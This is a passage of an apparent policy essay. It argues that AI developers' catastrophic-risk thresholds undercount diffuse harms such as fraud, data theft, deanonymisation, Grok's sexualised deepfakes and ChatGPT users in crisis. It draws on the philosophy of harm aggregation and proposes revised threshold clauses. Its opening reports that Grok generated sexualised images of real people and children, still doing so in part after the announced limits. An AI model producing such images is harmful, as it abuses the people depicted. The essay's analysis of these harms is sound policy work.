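On 8 January, X let only paying users make images with the Grok account, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, X said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the limits didn't apply to Grok's own app or website. In June, the International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the Grok platform.

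X justified these changes with its content rules, citing "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. xAI's safety framework, dated 31 December (xAI, 2025), covers malicious use and loss of control. Its scope includes, but is not limited to, the catastrophic risks defined in California law. In its June revision, xAI (2026) said it would keep evaluating whether emerging kinds of risk meet its "significance and severity thresholds", so it could in principle decide that mass sexual abuse imagery does. But X's public response relied on moderation, and neither of the two changes it announced depended on a model reaching a capability threshold.

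Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. But Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom could therefore investigate how images spread on X, but not how the separate Grok app created illegal ones. Britain's data-protection regulator opened its own investigation into both companies.

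Ofcom had still not reached a decision by mid-October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The EU opened a case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. One question, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), is whether X should have sent regulators a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Like a safety framework, this duty requires the company to consider harm before release. It also covers gender-based violence and harm to mental well-being, which the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind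 and Anthropic don't list as domains. The case was still unresolved in early December.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in October 2025. It estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, which gives these numbers:

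- 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent
- 800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania

Some people may belong to both groups, so adding the numbers could count them twice. If the shares stayed the same, every additional 100 million weekly users would add 150,000 people to the first group and 70,000 to the second. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that small changes in how it measures them can change the result a lot.

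These figures count people in distress and don't show that ChatGPT caused that distress. Many users would have felt the same without a chatbot, and some may have got useful help from one. The figures do show how many vulnerable people a poor reply could reach. A model that handled 99% of the suicidal users well would still fail 12,000 people in a week.

OpenAI responded by retraining the model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It reported that the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% on a test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for new models. OpenAI did all of this outside its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for mental health.

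Yet this harm comes closer to meeting OpenAI's criteria than fraud or the Grok images do. The severity floor is set at thousands of deaths, and death is irremediable. If poor replies led to one extra death for every 400 people in the first group, the total would be 3,000. Nobody has shown that the rate is anywhere near that high, and it may be zero, or negative if the model prevents more deaths than it contributes to. But how large the effect is and whether the model causes it are questions that threat modeling is meant to answer.

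### How the ordinary tools performed

Defenders of narrow thresholds can say that these three harms belong to content rules, age checks and baseline tests. A capability threshold would be a poor fit for any of them, because most modern models can write to a lonely pensioner or talk to a suicidal teenager, and nearly all would cross it. The rules, checks and tests apply to every model and set no minimum severity, so a moderator can remove one picture of one child without asking how many others exist.

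Some research on frontier risk takes a similar view. Bengio and colleagues present their focus on emerging risks as a complement to other assessments of human rights, fairness and privacy. They note that scams and non-consensual intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their first draft defined only capability-based categories of malicious use. After workshops with outside experts, they widened it to cover discrimination, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, arguing that a focus on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities neglects the hazards of current models.

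Content rules have a mixed record. X's restriction of 8 January worked quickly, so the company evidently had an effective measure available, but it acted only after nine days and millions of images. Removal was slower, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still online on 15 January. Staffing may partly explain these delays, since Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

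Victims also have to find the material before they can report it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to deepfake pornography. Those counts include old search records for pages that may never have held an image. The search found live manipulated pictures of eight members, all women. The paper's main criticism of EU rules is that they act after the harm and depend on the victim to report it.

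An age check tests the person using a service, so it doesn't protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded. It also doesn't protect older people from fraud when the criminal is the one using the chatbot. Ofcom did get X to fix a problem that let some accounts without a verified age see pornography, in circumstances unrelated to Grok. But Vergnolle found that X's risk reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access. X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", and none of its three annual reports assessed Grok.

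The rules on fraud show a similar weakness. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) set out evidence that millions of scam advertisements had appeared billions of times on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission, Meta hadn't sufficiently assessed tactics such as AI-generated videos in which public figures seem to recommend an investment, and the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest these findings.

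Baseline tests look more promising, at least for mental health. OpenAI could measure a specific failure, change the model and measure again, which no one has done for gradual loss of privacy. A score of 91% still means that about one reply in eleven fell short, although the company chose hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. Short tests can also miss what happens over weeks of conversation. In August 2025, the month the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company over his suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. OpenAI's October announcement also named no score below which the company would hold a model back, whereas a capability threshold, despite its faults, ties a test result to a promised action.

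Moving these harms into the safety frameworks wouldn't fix that by itself. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it reviewed below 25% on how well the company defined the risk it would tolerate. A company that rates abuse imagery as low risk in a report to regulators could easily do the same in a framework it both writes and judges.

The EU has since tried a more direct rule, which from 2 December 2026 bans AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban also covers systems whose lack of reasonable and effective safeguards makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. Like a capability threshold, the ban depends on what a system can produce and on its safeguards, but it has no severity floor of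 the kind found in company frameworks, so regulators can act before the harm reaches a large scale. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban is the best way forward when the EU has yet to enforce its existing rules against X. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to enforce the ban fully and extend it to the websites that direct people to these tools and to the misuse of open-weight models.

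## Whether many small harms should count like one disaster

Regulators can enforce the EU's new ban before an image tool has many victims, whereas OpenAI's thresholds concern harm on a catastrophic scale. People who think that company thresholds leave out too much usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Total harm matters, whether it comes from one disaster or from many small losses.
2. Diffuse harm from AI can add up to as much as a catastrophe.
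3. Capability thresholds leave out most diffuse harm.
4. Nothing else limits that harm adequately.
5. Therefore, capability thresholds undercount harm.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the four premises. For almost fifty years, philosophers have disputed the premise that total harm matters, though it sounds like the most obvious of the four.

### Full aggregation

Full aggregation is the view that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends it by arguing that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's premature death. He uses a chain of comparisons in which enough mutilations are worse than one death, a larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches, with more victims at each step. If each comparison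 is right, and "worse than" carries over from one to the next, the headaches are worse than the death.

An opponent can break the chain by naming an injury that no number of slightly milder ones could outweigh. That is hard, because few people would say that one broken ankle is worse than a sprained ankle for everybody on Earth. The opponent can also deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. But then some choices have no right answer. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the headaches are worse than the broken legs, and the broken legs are worse than the death, but the headaches are less bad than the death, then each option is worse than one of the others.

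Norcross also points out that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, yet few people think the government must impose one. Drivers accept some of the risk, but children and pedestrians die too. Carlson (2008) replies in *Aggregating harms* that Norcross's main argument depends on a false assumption and that the comparison with speed limits is dubious.

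The comparison matters for AI because much of the benefit of releasing a model consists of small conveniences for hundreds of millions of people. If small losses can never add up to outweigh a death, neither can small conveniences. A company that defends a release by its total benefits should therefore be willing to add up the release's small harms too.

### The case against adding up

In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) denied that suffering adds up across people. He wrote that minor headaches in a large crowd do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". By the same reasoning, when thieves cost 100 million people $10 each, no one person loses $1 billion.

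T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a reason for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for a contractualist, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On the usual version, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf. In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident in a television station's transmitter room leaves a man, Jones, in severe pain, and rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a football match. No viewer has as strong an objection as Jones does, so it makes no difference how many are watching.

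This reasoning has trouble when the individual losses are equal. Suppose a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each swimmer has the same objection to drowning, so it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Some contractualists answer that one of the five could object to the coin toss because the lifeguard would be acting as if that swimmer weren't there, when the swimmer's presence ought to break the tie.

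That answer doesn't help when the losses are almost equal. Derek Parfit compared one person who suffers agony for a hundred years with a million people who each suffer it for one day less. If only the strongest individual objection counts, a rescuer should help the one person, which is hard to believe. In *Innumerate ethics* (1978), Parfit had already objected that Taurek's reasoning would remove the duty to relieve one stranger's agony before another's minor pain.

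### Limited aggregation

Many philosophers want to add up serious losses but not trivial ones. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed a principle for doing so, which he called Aggregate Relevant Claims. *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out clause by clause, and it works roughly like this:

1. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help. The claim is stronger if the person stands to lose more, or is worse off to begin with.
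2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
3. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

In *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by considering each person's point of view. You have a duty to put up with a sore throat if that would save a stranger's life, so everyone with a sore throat should agree that the stranger comes first, however many of them there are. But you are allowed to save your own arm instead of a stranger's life. People who would each lose an arm therefore don't have to agree that the stranger comes first, and a large enough group of them can outweigh one death.

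Philosophers who want a boundary disagree about exactly where it lies. F. M. Kamm, whose work Voorhoeve builds on, has argued that curing 10,000 people of paraplegia could not outweigh saving one life. Voorhoeve thinks it would be absurd for a health service to follow that rule. Mann (2026) defends limited aggregation in a thesis, calling it the Relevance View.

Most people don't seem to accept full aggregation, the view that enough very minor burdens can outweigh a death. Voorhoeve and Luptakova put medical dilemmas to a representative sample of 389 people in the UK (*How Do People Balance Death Against Lesser Burdens?*, 2021). The overwhelming majority gave answers that didn't fit the standard principles for allocating health resources, which are fully aggregative. This is evidence about what the public would accept, although popular views on such questions can be inconsistent.

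Limited aggregation can also leave everyone worse off when a choice is repeated. Parfit imagined a community of about a million people and a choice between giving one person an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. A limited aggregator would presumably choose the year. But if the community did this once for each member, everyone would gain one year, whereas choosing the minutes every time would give each of them about a million minutes, or 1.9 years.

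Data theft resembles the repeated choice because the same people's data is stolen again and again. Someone who loses $10 in each of 200 thefts has lost $2,000, but none of it would count under a rule that dismissed each loss as trivial.

### What each view implies for a breach

Suppose a developer has the staff to build only one of two safeguards. One would prevent a single death. The other would prevent either the $10 thefts from 100 million people or the fraud described earlier, in which 50,000 pensioners each lose $20,000, half their savings.

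| View | Thefts or one death? | Pension fraud or one death? |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Prevent the thefts, if their total outweighs a life | Prevent the fraud, if its total outweighs a life |
| No aggregation | Prevent the death | Prevent the death |
| Limited aggregation | Prevent the death | Depends on whether a person may keep $20,000 instead of saving a stranger |

Someone who adds up all harms, however small, still has to decide how much each small loss counts. If people would accept up to a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid losing $10, then 100 million such losses are about as bad as 100 deaths. If they would accept only a one-in-a-billion risk, the same losses are less bad than one death.

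Direct conflicts like the one in the table are less common than they seem. Taurek and Scanlon don't claim that small losses are unimportant when nothing larger competes with them. If a safeguard against data theft requires honest users to spend a few seconds on identity checks, both sides have only small claims, and a limited aggregator would add them up. Someone who rejects all aggregation would look for the person with the strongest objection, who may well be the woman in the insurer's files who is hiding from a violent partner. So rejecting aggregation is a poor reason to ignore breaches altogether, though it can be a reason to test for biological weapons first when time is short.

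Companies and legislators also add up losses already, since a billion dollars in damage is nearly always a total across many people or shareholders. By setting a dollar floor beside one for deaths, they imply an exchange rate. California's floors of $1 billion and 50 deaths or serious injuries imply about $20 million per victim, and the lowest readings of OpenAI's floors, $100 billion and 1,000 victims, imply about $100 million. Someone who accepts such a dollar floor can't consistently object to adding up money losses across people, but can still object to adding them up across incidents.

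### Small risks of grave harm

An average loss of $10 can include a tiny chance of something terrible. Suppose one stolen record in 10 million leads to a death, for instance because a violent partner finds the victim's new address. A breach of 100 million records would then lead to ten deaths, though nobody would know in advance who would die.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, explains why the treatment of risk matters for limited aggregation. If 100 million people each face a one-in-10-million risk of death, about ten are expected to die. On the ex ante view, each person's claim depends on her own risk beforehand. That risk is trivial, so the 100 million claims would lose to one person's certain death. On the ex post view, the ten deaths count in full, whoever the victims turn out to be.

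Francis considers the ex ante result unacceptable. He compares one named man facing certain death with a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. On the ex ante view we should save the man, because each New Yorker's risk is only one in 10,000. A limited aggregator who agrees with Francis should count the rare deaths that follow from a breach.

The same reasoning affects catastrophic thresholds. Francis asks whether to save 100 Texans from certain death or to remove a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers die. Someone who adds up harms across people would protect New York, since that saves 800 lives on average. On the most common ex ante and ex post views, we should save the Texans, because it is unlikely that any New Yorker will die.

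A small chance of an engineered pandemic has the same structure as the threat to New York. So a developer who used a standard version of limited aggregation to dismiss the $10 losses might also have to rank pandemic prevention below preventing a few certain deaths. Francis's version avoids this by treating a small risk of death as relevant to a certain death. But he acknowledges that limited aggregation can produce circular preferences like the trolley driver's, even when no risk is involved.

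### Harms too small to notice

Some of these losses are so small that the victim can't detect them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button once. Each press increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount they can't notice, but after a thousand presses they are all in agony. On average, each press adds a thousandth of the full pain to each of a thousand people, which in total is as much pain as torturing one person completely.

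A developer's release of a model can have a similar effect. If it raises each American's expected loss from data theft by ten cents a year, nobody will notice, but the total loss across 300 million people is $30 million a year.

Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that we shouldn't ignore such acts, but finds his arguments highly questionable, including the claim that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Her doubt matters little for money, because ten cents is a real loss even if the person who loses it never notices. It matters more for gradual privacy loss. If a new model could infer a nurse's depression from her posts, but nobody has used it to do so, it isn't obvious that she has lost anything yet.

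Parfit also changed his mind about shared responsibility. He had argued that we must sometimes judge people by what they do together, even if no one person's act makes a difference. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that this had been a mistake and that we never need to appeal to such joint effects.

Parfit's later view works well when each developer's release does a little harm to many people, since the developer can add up that harm. It is harder to apply when three companies sell equally capable models and a criminal refused by one can use another. Each company can then truthfully say that its own release made no difference. Judging the three releases together would avoid that result, which is a reason to keep something like his earlier view for companies, even if he was right to drop it for individuals.

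### When a disaster is worse than its sum

Even someone who adds up every small loss can think that a disaster deserves extra weight. Safety engineers have a way to express this, called a frequency-severity or FN criterion. It limits how often accidents of each size may happen:

F(N) = C / N^a

Here F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, C is the limit for accidents that kill at least one, and a controls how much rarer large accidents must be. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes C as the base point of the limit line and a as its slope. A criterion can also include a cut-off beyond which no accident is tolerable, according to the same text.

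Suppose C is once in 1,000 years. If a = 1, an accident that kills at least 100 people must be 100 times rarer, so it may happen at most once in 100,000 years. If a = 2, it must be 10,000 times rarer, or at most once in 10 million years.

In a presentation on these criteria, Høj calls a slope of 1 risk neutral and a slope of 2 strongly risk averse. He converts the slope into a weight for each death. If preventing a single death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, then with a slope of 2 each death in a 100-death accident counts as 700 million francs, and the whole accident counts as much as 10,000 separate deaths. Høj warns decision-makers to consider carefully whether they really want that.

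Engineers designed these criteria for deaths, but the same weighting can be tried on financial losses. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would lead to 60,000 more successful email frauds a year, each causing a loss of $250,000. The table shows how many $1 billion disasters those frauds would equal if an incident's weight is proportional to its size raised to the power a.

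| Value of a | $1 billion disasters with the same weight as the email frauds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

The result depends almost entirely on a. When a is about 1.33, a year of added email fraud counts as much as one $1 billion disaster, and when a is 2, it counts for almost nothing. A single-incident clause gives the frauds no weight at all, which no value of a does. A legislator who believes a should be 2 could still use the clause as a shortcut with little error, but one who believes it should be 1.2 would be ignoring the equivalent of almost three such disasters a year.

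There are good reasons to choose a value above 1. A large disaster can disable the hospitals, insurers and neighbours who could help the victims of a small one. When Change Healthcare stopped processing claims, thousands of medical practices lost income at the same time, so they couldn't all borrow from one another. At the extreme, human extinction would leave nobody to recover and prevent every later generation from living.

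But a larger incident isn't always harder to reverse or more damaging to the capacity to recover. A large outage can be over in a month, while one patient's stolen diagnosis stays public for life. Many small incidents can also reduce the capacity to recover. If criminals steal enough dates of birth and identity numbers, banks and hospitals can no longer use them to check who somebody is, and later fraud becomes easier to commit and harder to undo. These considerations support giving extra weight to harm that people can't repair, and to single incidents only to the extent that they are harder to repair.

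Some risk analysts reject frequency-severity limits altogether. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that these limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They recommend minimising expected disutility, which is the average harm from accidents. In *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, Evans and Høj (2023) attribute part of the problem to judging a system by the point where it does worst against the limit.

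An invented example shows why that can go wrong. Take a limit with a = 1 and C at one in 100 years. Plant A has only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people once in 9,000 years. The limit for an accident that size is once in 10,000 years, so the plant fails. Plant B has accidents that kill 1, 10 or 100 people, and at each size it just meets the limit. It passes, even though its accidents kill an average of 0.028 people a year and Plant A's kill only 0.011.

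Evans and Verlander recommend an alternative that would let regulators still give disasters some extra weight, by building it into the measure of harm, and then add large and small incidents together. Regulators would have to decide how much extra weight to give. The method also wouldn't show who bears the harm, which matters when the people in a stolen file never agreed to the risk and got nothing from the model.

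### Whether the totals are large enough

The premise that diffuse AI harm can equal a catastrophe rests on estimates with wide margins of error. Anterola and colleagues put the added harm from cybercrime at about $68 billion a year, but they guessed many of their inputs. The two estimates for the Equifax breach differ more than sixfold, and nobody has a credible total for privacy loss.

Whether a steady harm qualifies also depends on how long it is counted. At $68 billion a year, the harm would pass $100 billion in about 18 months. Given enough time, almost any steady harm would reach any fixed minimum, so cars, alcohol and email would all qualify as catastrophes.

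A fairer comparison uses expected harm per year. A $100 billion disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has an expected harm of $1 billion a year. The cybercrime estimate is 68 times as high, so it could be 50 times too high and still exceed the disaster's expected harm. On this comparison, the premise looks fairly safe for cybercrime, but much less so for other diffuse harms or for anyone who gives disasters a large extra weight.

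Capability thresholds leave out some diffuse harms, but not all. A cyber threshold set for attacks on banks also covers many break-ins at clinics, as discussed in the earlier comparison of large and small attacks. Google DeepMind's reference to expected harm could cover more. Thresholds are much more likely to leave out phishing, investment fraud, deanonymisation and abuse imagery, because a model doesn't need exceptional hacking ability to help with any of them.

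### Who should deal with diffuse harm

Someone can accept all of this and still want narrow thresholds because they think other people should deal with diffuse harm. There are four main arguments for this division of labour.

Each harm that a developer adds to its framework leaves less time to test for the others, and a mistake about a biological weapon could be impossible to recover from.

Raman and colleagues, who want broader thresholds, acknowledge that capability tests avoid the compounding uncertainties of estimating likelihoods, and that a model of every possible risk would be extremely difficult to build. They recommend starting with a limited number of scenarios. However, some regulators do estimate widespread harm. Raman and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration considers a medical device's chance of malfunction, its chance of harming a patient and the number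 of patients exposed. That method suits data theft better than gradual privacy loss.

Small harms give society time to learn and make corrections after the fact in a way that a pandemic doesn't. For example, the average American victim of identity theft lost far less in 2021 than in 2008. Alkarmi and colleagues credit the drop largely to banks' own improvements, in which AI developers had no part.

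Data-protection regulators, the police and consumer agencies already have legal powers over breaches and fraud. They also have more democratic authority than a company to decide how much surveillance or fraud a society should tolerate.

Correction is the most convincing of these supports, but it requires someone to notice the harm and still be able to act. A 20% rise in cybercrime would be too small to detect in the available data. Raman and colleagues point out that a developer can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has released. Society can still improve its defences if an open-weight model turns out to help thieves.

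Existing law also mostly targets the wrong party for this purpose. It punishes the thief, if the police find him, or the company that failed to protect its records. A bank sees only the fraud against its own customers, and a clinic sees only the theft of its own data, but the developer of a hosted model may be the only organisation that can see the same user writing to five hundred clinics.

Drawing on Khlaaf and colleagues (2024), Raman and colleagues argue that narrow thresholds neglect current hazards. They also worry about harm from combining frontier models with smaller, specialised tools, and they argue that a list of dangerous capabilities lets the industry avoid accountability for slow effects such as large-scale discrimination. They think the most probable insidious risks come from the cumulative effect of AI in critical domains. They want thresholds to address small harms that compound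 as well as single catastrophes.

They propose a less demanding division of labour than that might suggest. Developers would still be responsible for estimating the risk of single catastrophic events. For harms that build up over time, researchers and civil society would assess their severity, governments would set the level that society accepts, and developers would keep their models below it. This answers the objection that companies lack the authority to decide such questions, but it gives developers nothing definite to do about these harms until a government sets the level.

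The premise that nothing else adequately limits diffuse harm is therefore true only of some harms. Banks have done well at limiting the harm from stolen card numbers. Efforts to limit the harm from investment fraud against older people and from the images Grok made have been much less successful. Nobody has done much to limit lawful deanonymisation, where there may be no offence for the police to investigate.

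### Undercounting by design and by oversight

A company or legislature can undercount a harm by design, because it considered the harm and left it out for a reason, or by oversight, because nobody decided whether to count it. Both can result in the same wording, but critics need a different argument against each.

OpenAI publicly explained why it left out persuasion, so the omission was deliberate. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is also deliberate. A critic has to show that the reasoning is bad, for example by arguing that slow harm with an inadequate remedy can be worse than sudden harm with a good one.

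OpenAI doesn't say whether to add up crimes committed by its customers. This looks more like an oversight, since the company did consider adding up crimes committed by an AI system itself. Google DeepMind's failure to define "high impact" may be another oversight. A sentence of clarification from each company would help, and neither would have to give up any principle to write it.

Numerical harm thresholds are harder to classify. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that the company gave no rigorous justification for these numbers, and that such unexplained thresholds are easy to manipulate. She also pointed out that several models, each below the threshold,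 could exceed it together, and that the words "directly caused" leave out harm to which AI only contributes. Anthropic has since dropped the figures from its definition. The company clearly meant to set a high threshold, but it may not have meant to exclude every combination of smaller harms.

California's deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53 could also be either, since the drafting record doesn't explain it.

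Leaving a harm out of the thresholds, even deliberately, undercounts it only if nothing else addresses it. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover harms below its severity floor. Outsiders could check that claim if the company named the measure for each harm and published how well it worked, as it roughly did for conversations about suicide. A similar test of how often its models help with invoice fraud would show whether those measures address customers' small losses.

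## How thresholds could be rewritten to include diffuse harms

A safety framework could cover some diffuse harms by adding one sentence, and Meta has already written one. Its 2025 framework, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reproduces, lists "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" from large-scale fraud among its cyber outcomes. In the matching scenario, a model runs a whole scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than criminals charge each other for the same service. The clause doesn't require a single incident or a new kind of attack, but it also doesn't define "widespread", so Meta would have to decide how much fraud meets the threshold.

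Five further changes would make thresholds cover more of the harms they currently miss. Developers could adopt these changes voluntarily, and legislators could put most of them into law. The numbers in the sample clauses below are illustrative.

### Adding up incidents with a common cause

The simplest change replaces the single-incident clause with a rule for grouping incidents:

> Harm from separate incidents counts toward one total if the incidents have a common cause and happen within any 12-month period. Incidents have a common cause if the same people planned them, or if attackers used the same method to get past a model's safeguards.

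Under this rule, the six-week campaign against 20 hospitals would count as 60 deaths and $1.2 billion in damage. The words "any period" matter because a rule based on calendar years could miss a campaign that spans two of them. If a gang did $600 million of damage from July to December and another $600 million from January to June, neither year's total would reach $1 billion.

The clause is deliberately narrower than the insurers' phrase "one originating cause", but as a result it misses most everyday cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues estimate 60,000 extra email frauds a year, which would come from thousands of criminals whose only connection is that they use the same model to help commit them.

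Incident-reporting laws and capability thresholds need different rules. An incident-reporting law applies to particular events that have already happened, so it needs some link between them. A capability threshold concerns a model's expected effect on total crime, so a developer can add up the expected harm from all the model's users without linking individual crimes. Google DeepMind could make this change by replacing "high impact cyber attacks" in its threshold with "cyberattacks whose total impact over 12 months is high".

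The limit on any such total should depend on which harms the total includes. Raman and colleagues recommend stricter limits when a developer has considered fewer kinds of harm and when the harm would appear sooner. A company that counts only hacking losses should therefore set a lower limit than one that also counts fraud and loss of privacy, because its total leaves out more.

### A lower tier for cyberattacks and privacy

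Google DeepMind has a tracked level for weapons but none for cyberattacks. It could adapt the existing wording with few changes:

> The model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of cyberattacks that together cause significant but not severe harm within 12 months.

A level for privacy would need a test of its own, because nobody has to attack anything:

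> The model can name the owners of at least 25% of a standard set of anonymous accounts, with at least 90% of its answers correct, for less than $10 an account.

The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested on Hacker News users would have met all three conditions, though it would have barely met the one for accuracy. It gave 226 correct names and 25 wrong ones, an accuracy of 90.04%. Those users were unusually easy to find, so the standard set would have to include people who had tried to stay hidden.

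A lower tier should require less of developers than a critical one. Google DeepMind (2025) described its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, only for models at a critical level, while models at a tracked level get a simpler assessment. Anthropic similarly suggests that earlier thresholds for automated AI research could trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards. For data theft and deanonymisation, suitable safeguards might include limits on bulk requests, identity checks on the heaviest users, and a search for accounts that target many organisations.

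The main danger is that almost every new model would cross the cyber level, so evaluators would soon treat the result as a formality. Raman and colleagues try to prevent this by separating detectable increases in risk from substantial ones. For example, they say a 10% rise on one measure, such as accuracy, may be detectable without being substantial. Such a rise would prompt further testing, not stop a release. If any detectable increase could stop a release, developers would have an incentive not to build sensitive tests.

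For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they suggest that a model crosses the line if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points. That test doesn't work for common crimes. In the email fraud example, AI raises the success rate only from 17% to 20%, but on the 2 million existing attempts those three points are worth $15 billion a year:

2,000,000 × 0.03 × $250,000 = $15 billion

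A lower tier for frequent crimes should therefore limit the total harm, however small the improvement in each attempt.

A developer could also apply the basic safeguards to every model above the lower tier and hold a new review only when the estimated harm had risen by 25% since the last review. If each new model raised the estimate by 10%, the third would trigger a review, because the estimate would then be 33% higher. The developer would also have to update its estimate between releases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that new software flaws keep appearing while companies patch old ones, so what counts as an advanced capability keeps changing.

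Raman and colleagues suggest drawing a firm line earlier for weapons than for cyberattacks, because software patches are usually cheaper and faster than physical defences against a weapon. This is a good reason to keep the cyber tier flexible, so that developers can adjust their safeguards as defences improve. It doesn't apply to deanonymisation, because no patch can make a revealed name private again.

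### Counting people instead of dollars

A threshold could avoid the guess about what a stolen record costs its owner by counting the owners:

> A breach is severe if it exposes the personal data of 10 million people, or of 10% of a country's population. These limits are ten times lower if the data reveal health, sex life, religion or political opinions, and a thousand times lower if exposure puts the people in physical danger.

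The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a model. As adopted in 2016, it normally requires an organisation to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Where possible, the notice must give the kinds of people and records involved and their approximate numbers. If the risk to people is high, the organisation generally has to tell them too. A separate article gives extra protection to sensitive data, including data on health, sexuality, religion and politics. The GDPR sets no minimum financial loss for a notice and assigns no numerical weights, but regulators already receive most of the information that a threshold like this would need.

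The Equifax, Change Healthcare and MediSecure breaches would all be severe under the sample clause. The population share matters most in small countries. In a country of a million people, a theft of 100,000 ordinary records would count as severe, though the same number would be a tiny share of the American population. Raman and colleagues similarly note that infrastructure damage a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic elsewhere.

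The number of records exposed is an imperfect measure of harm. Ten million email addresses that criminals have traded for years would count as much as 10 million that had never leaked, even though stealing the new ones is worse. Regulators could reduce the count for data already in circulation. They would have to do so cautiously, because a large discount would mean that each breach made later breaches of the same data count for much less.

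Early counts are also unreliable, as the placeholder figure of 500 people at Change Healthcare showed. The GDPR allows organisations to provide information in phases, and a threshold could let developers do the same. It could also use broad bands. Raman and colleagues recommend graded scales for severity, with bands such as 0–10 and 11–100 deaths. On a similar scale for people affected, Change Healthcare's estimates of 190 million and 192.7 million would fall in the same band, so the developer wouldn't have to wait for the final number.

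The EU's Digital Services Act uses the number of users to decide which platforms must look for harm. An online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, even if nobody has proved that it has hurt anyone. These risks include those to fundamental rights, children and mental well-being. The platform must consider how severe and how probable the risks are, then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them.

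An equivalent rule for AI could require a yearly assessment of diffuse harm from any model with that many users, whatever it scored on capability tests. The EU AI Act already does part of this, since its criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk include the number of registered users and whether at least 10,000 businesses can use the model, as Raman and colleagues describe.

### Triggers based on observed misuse

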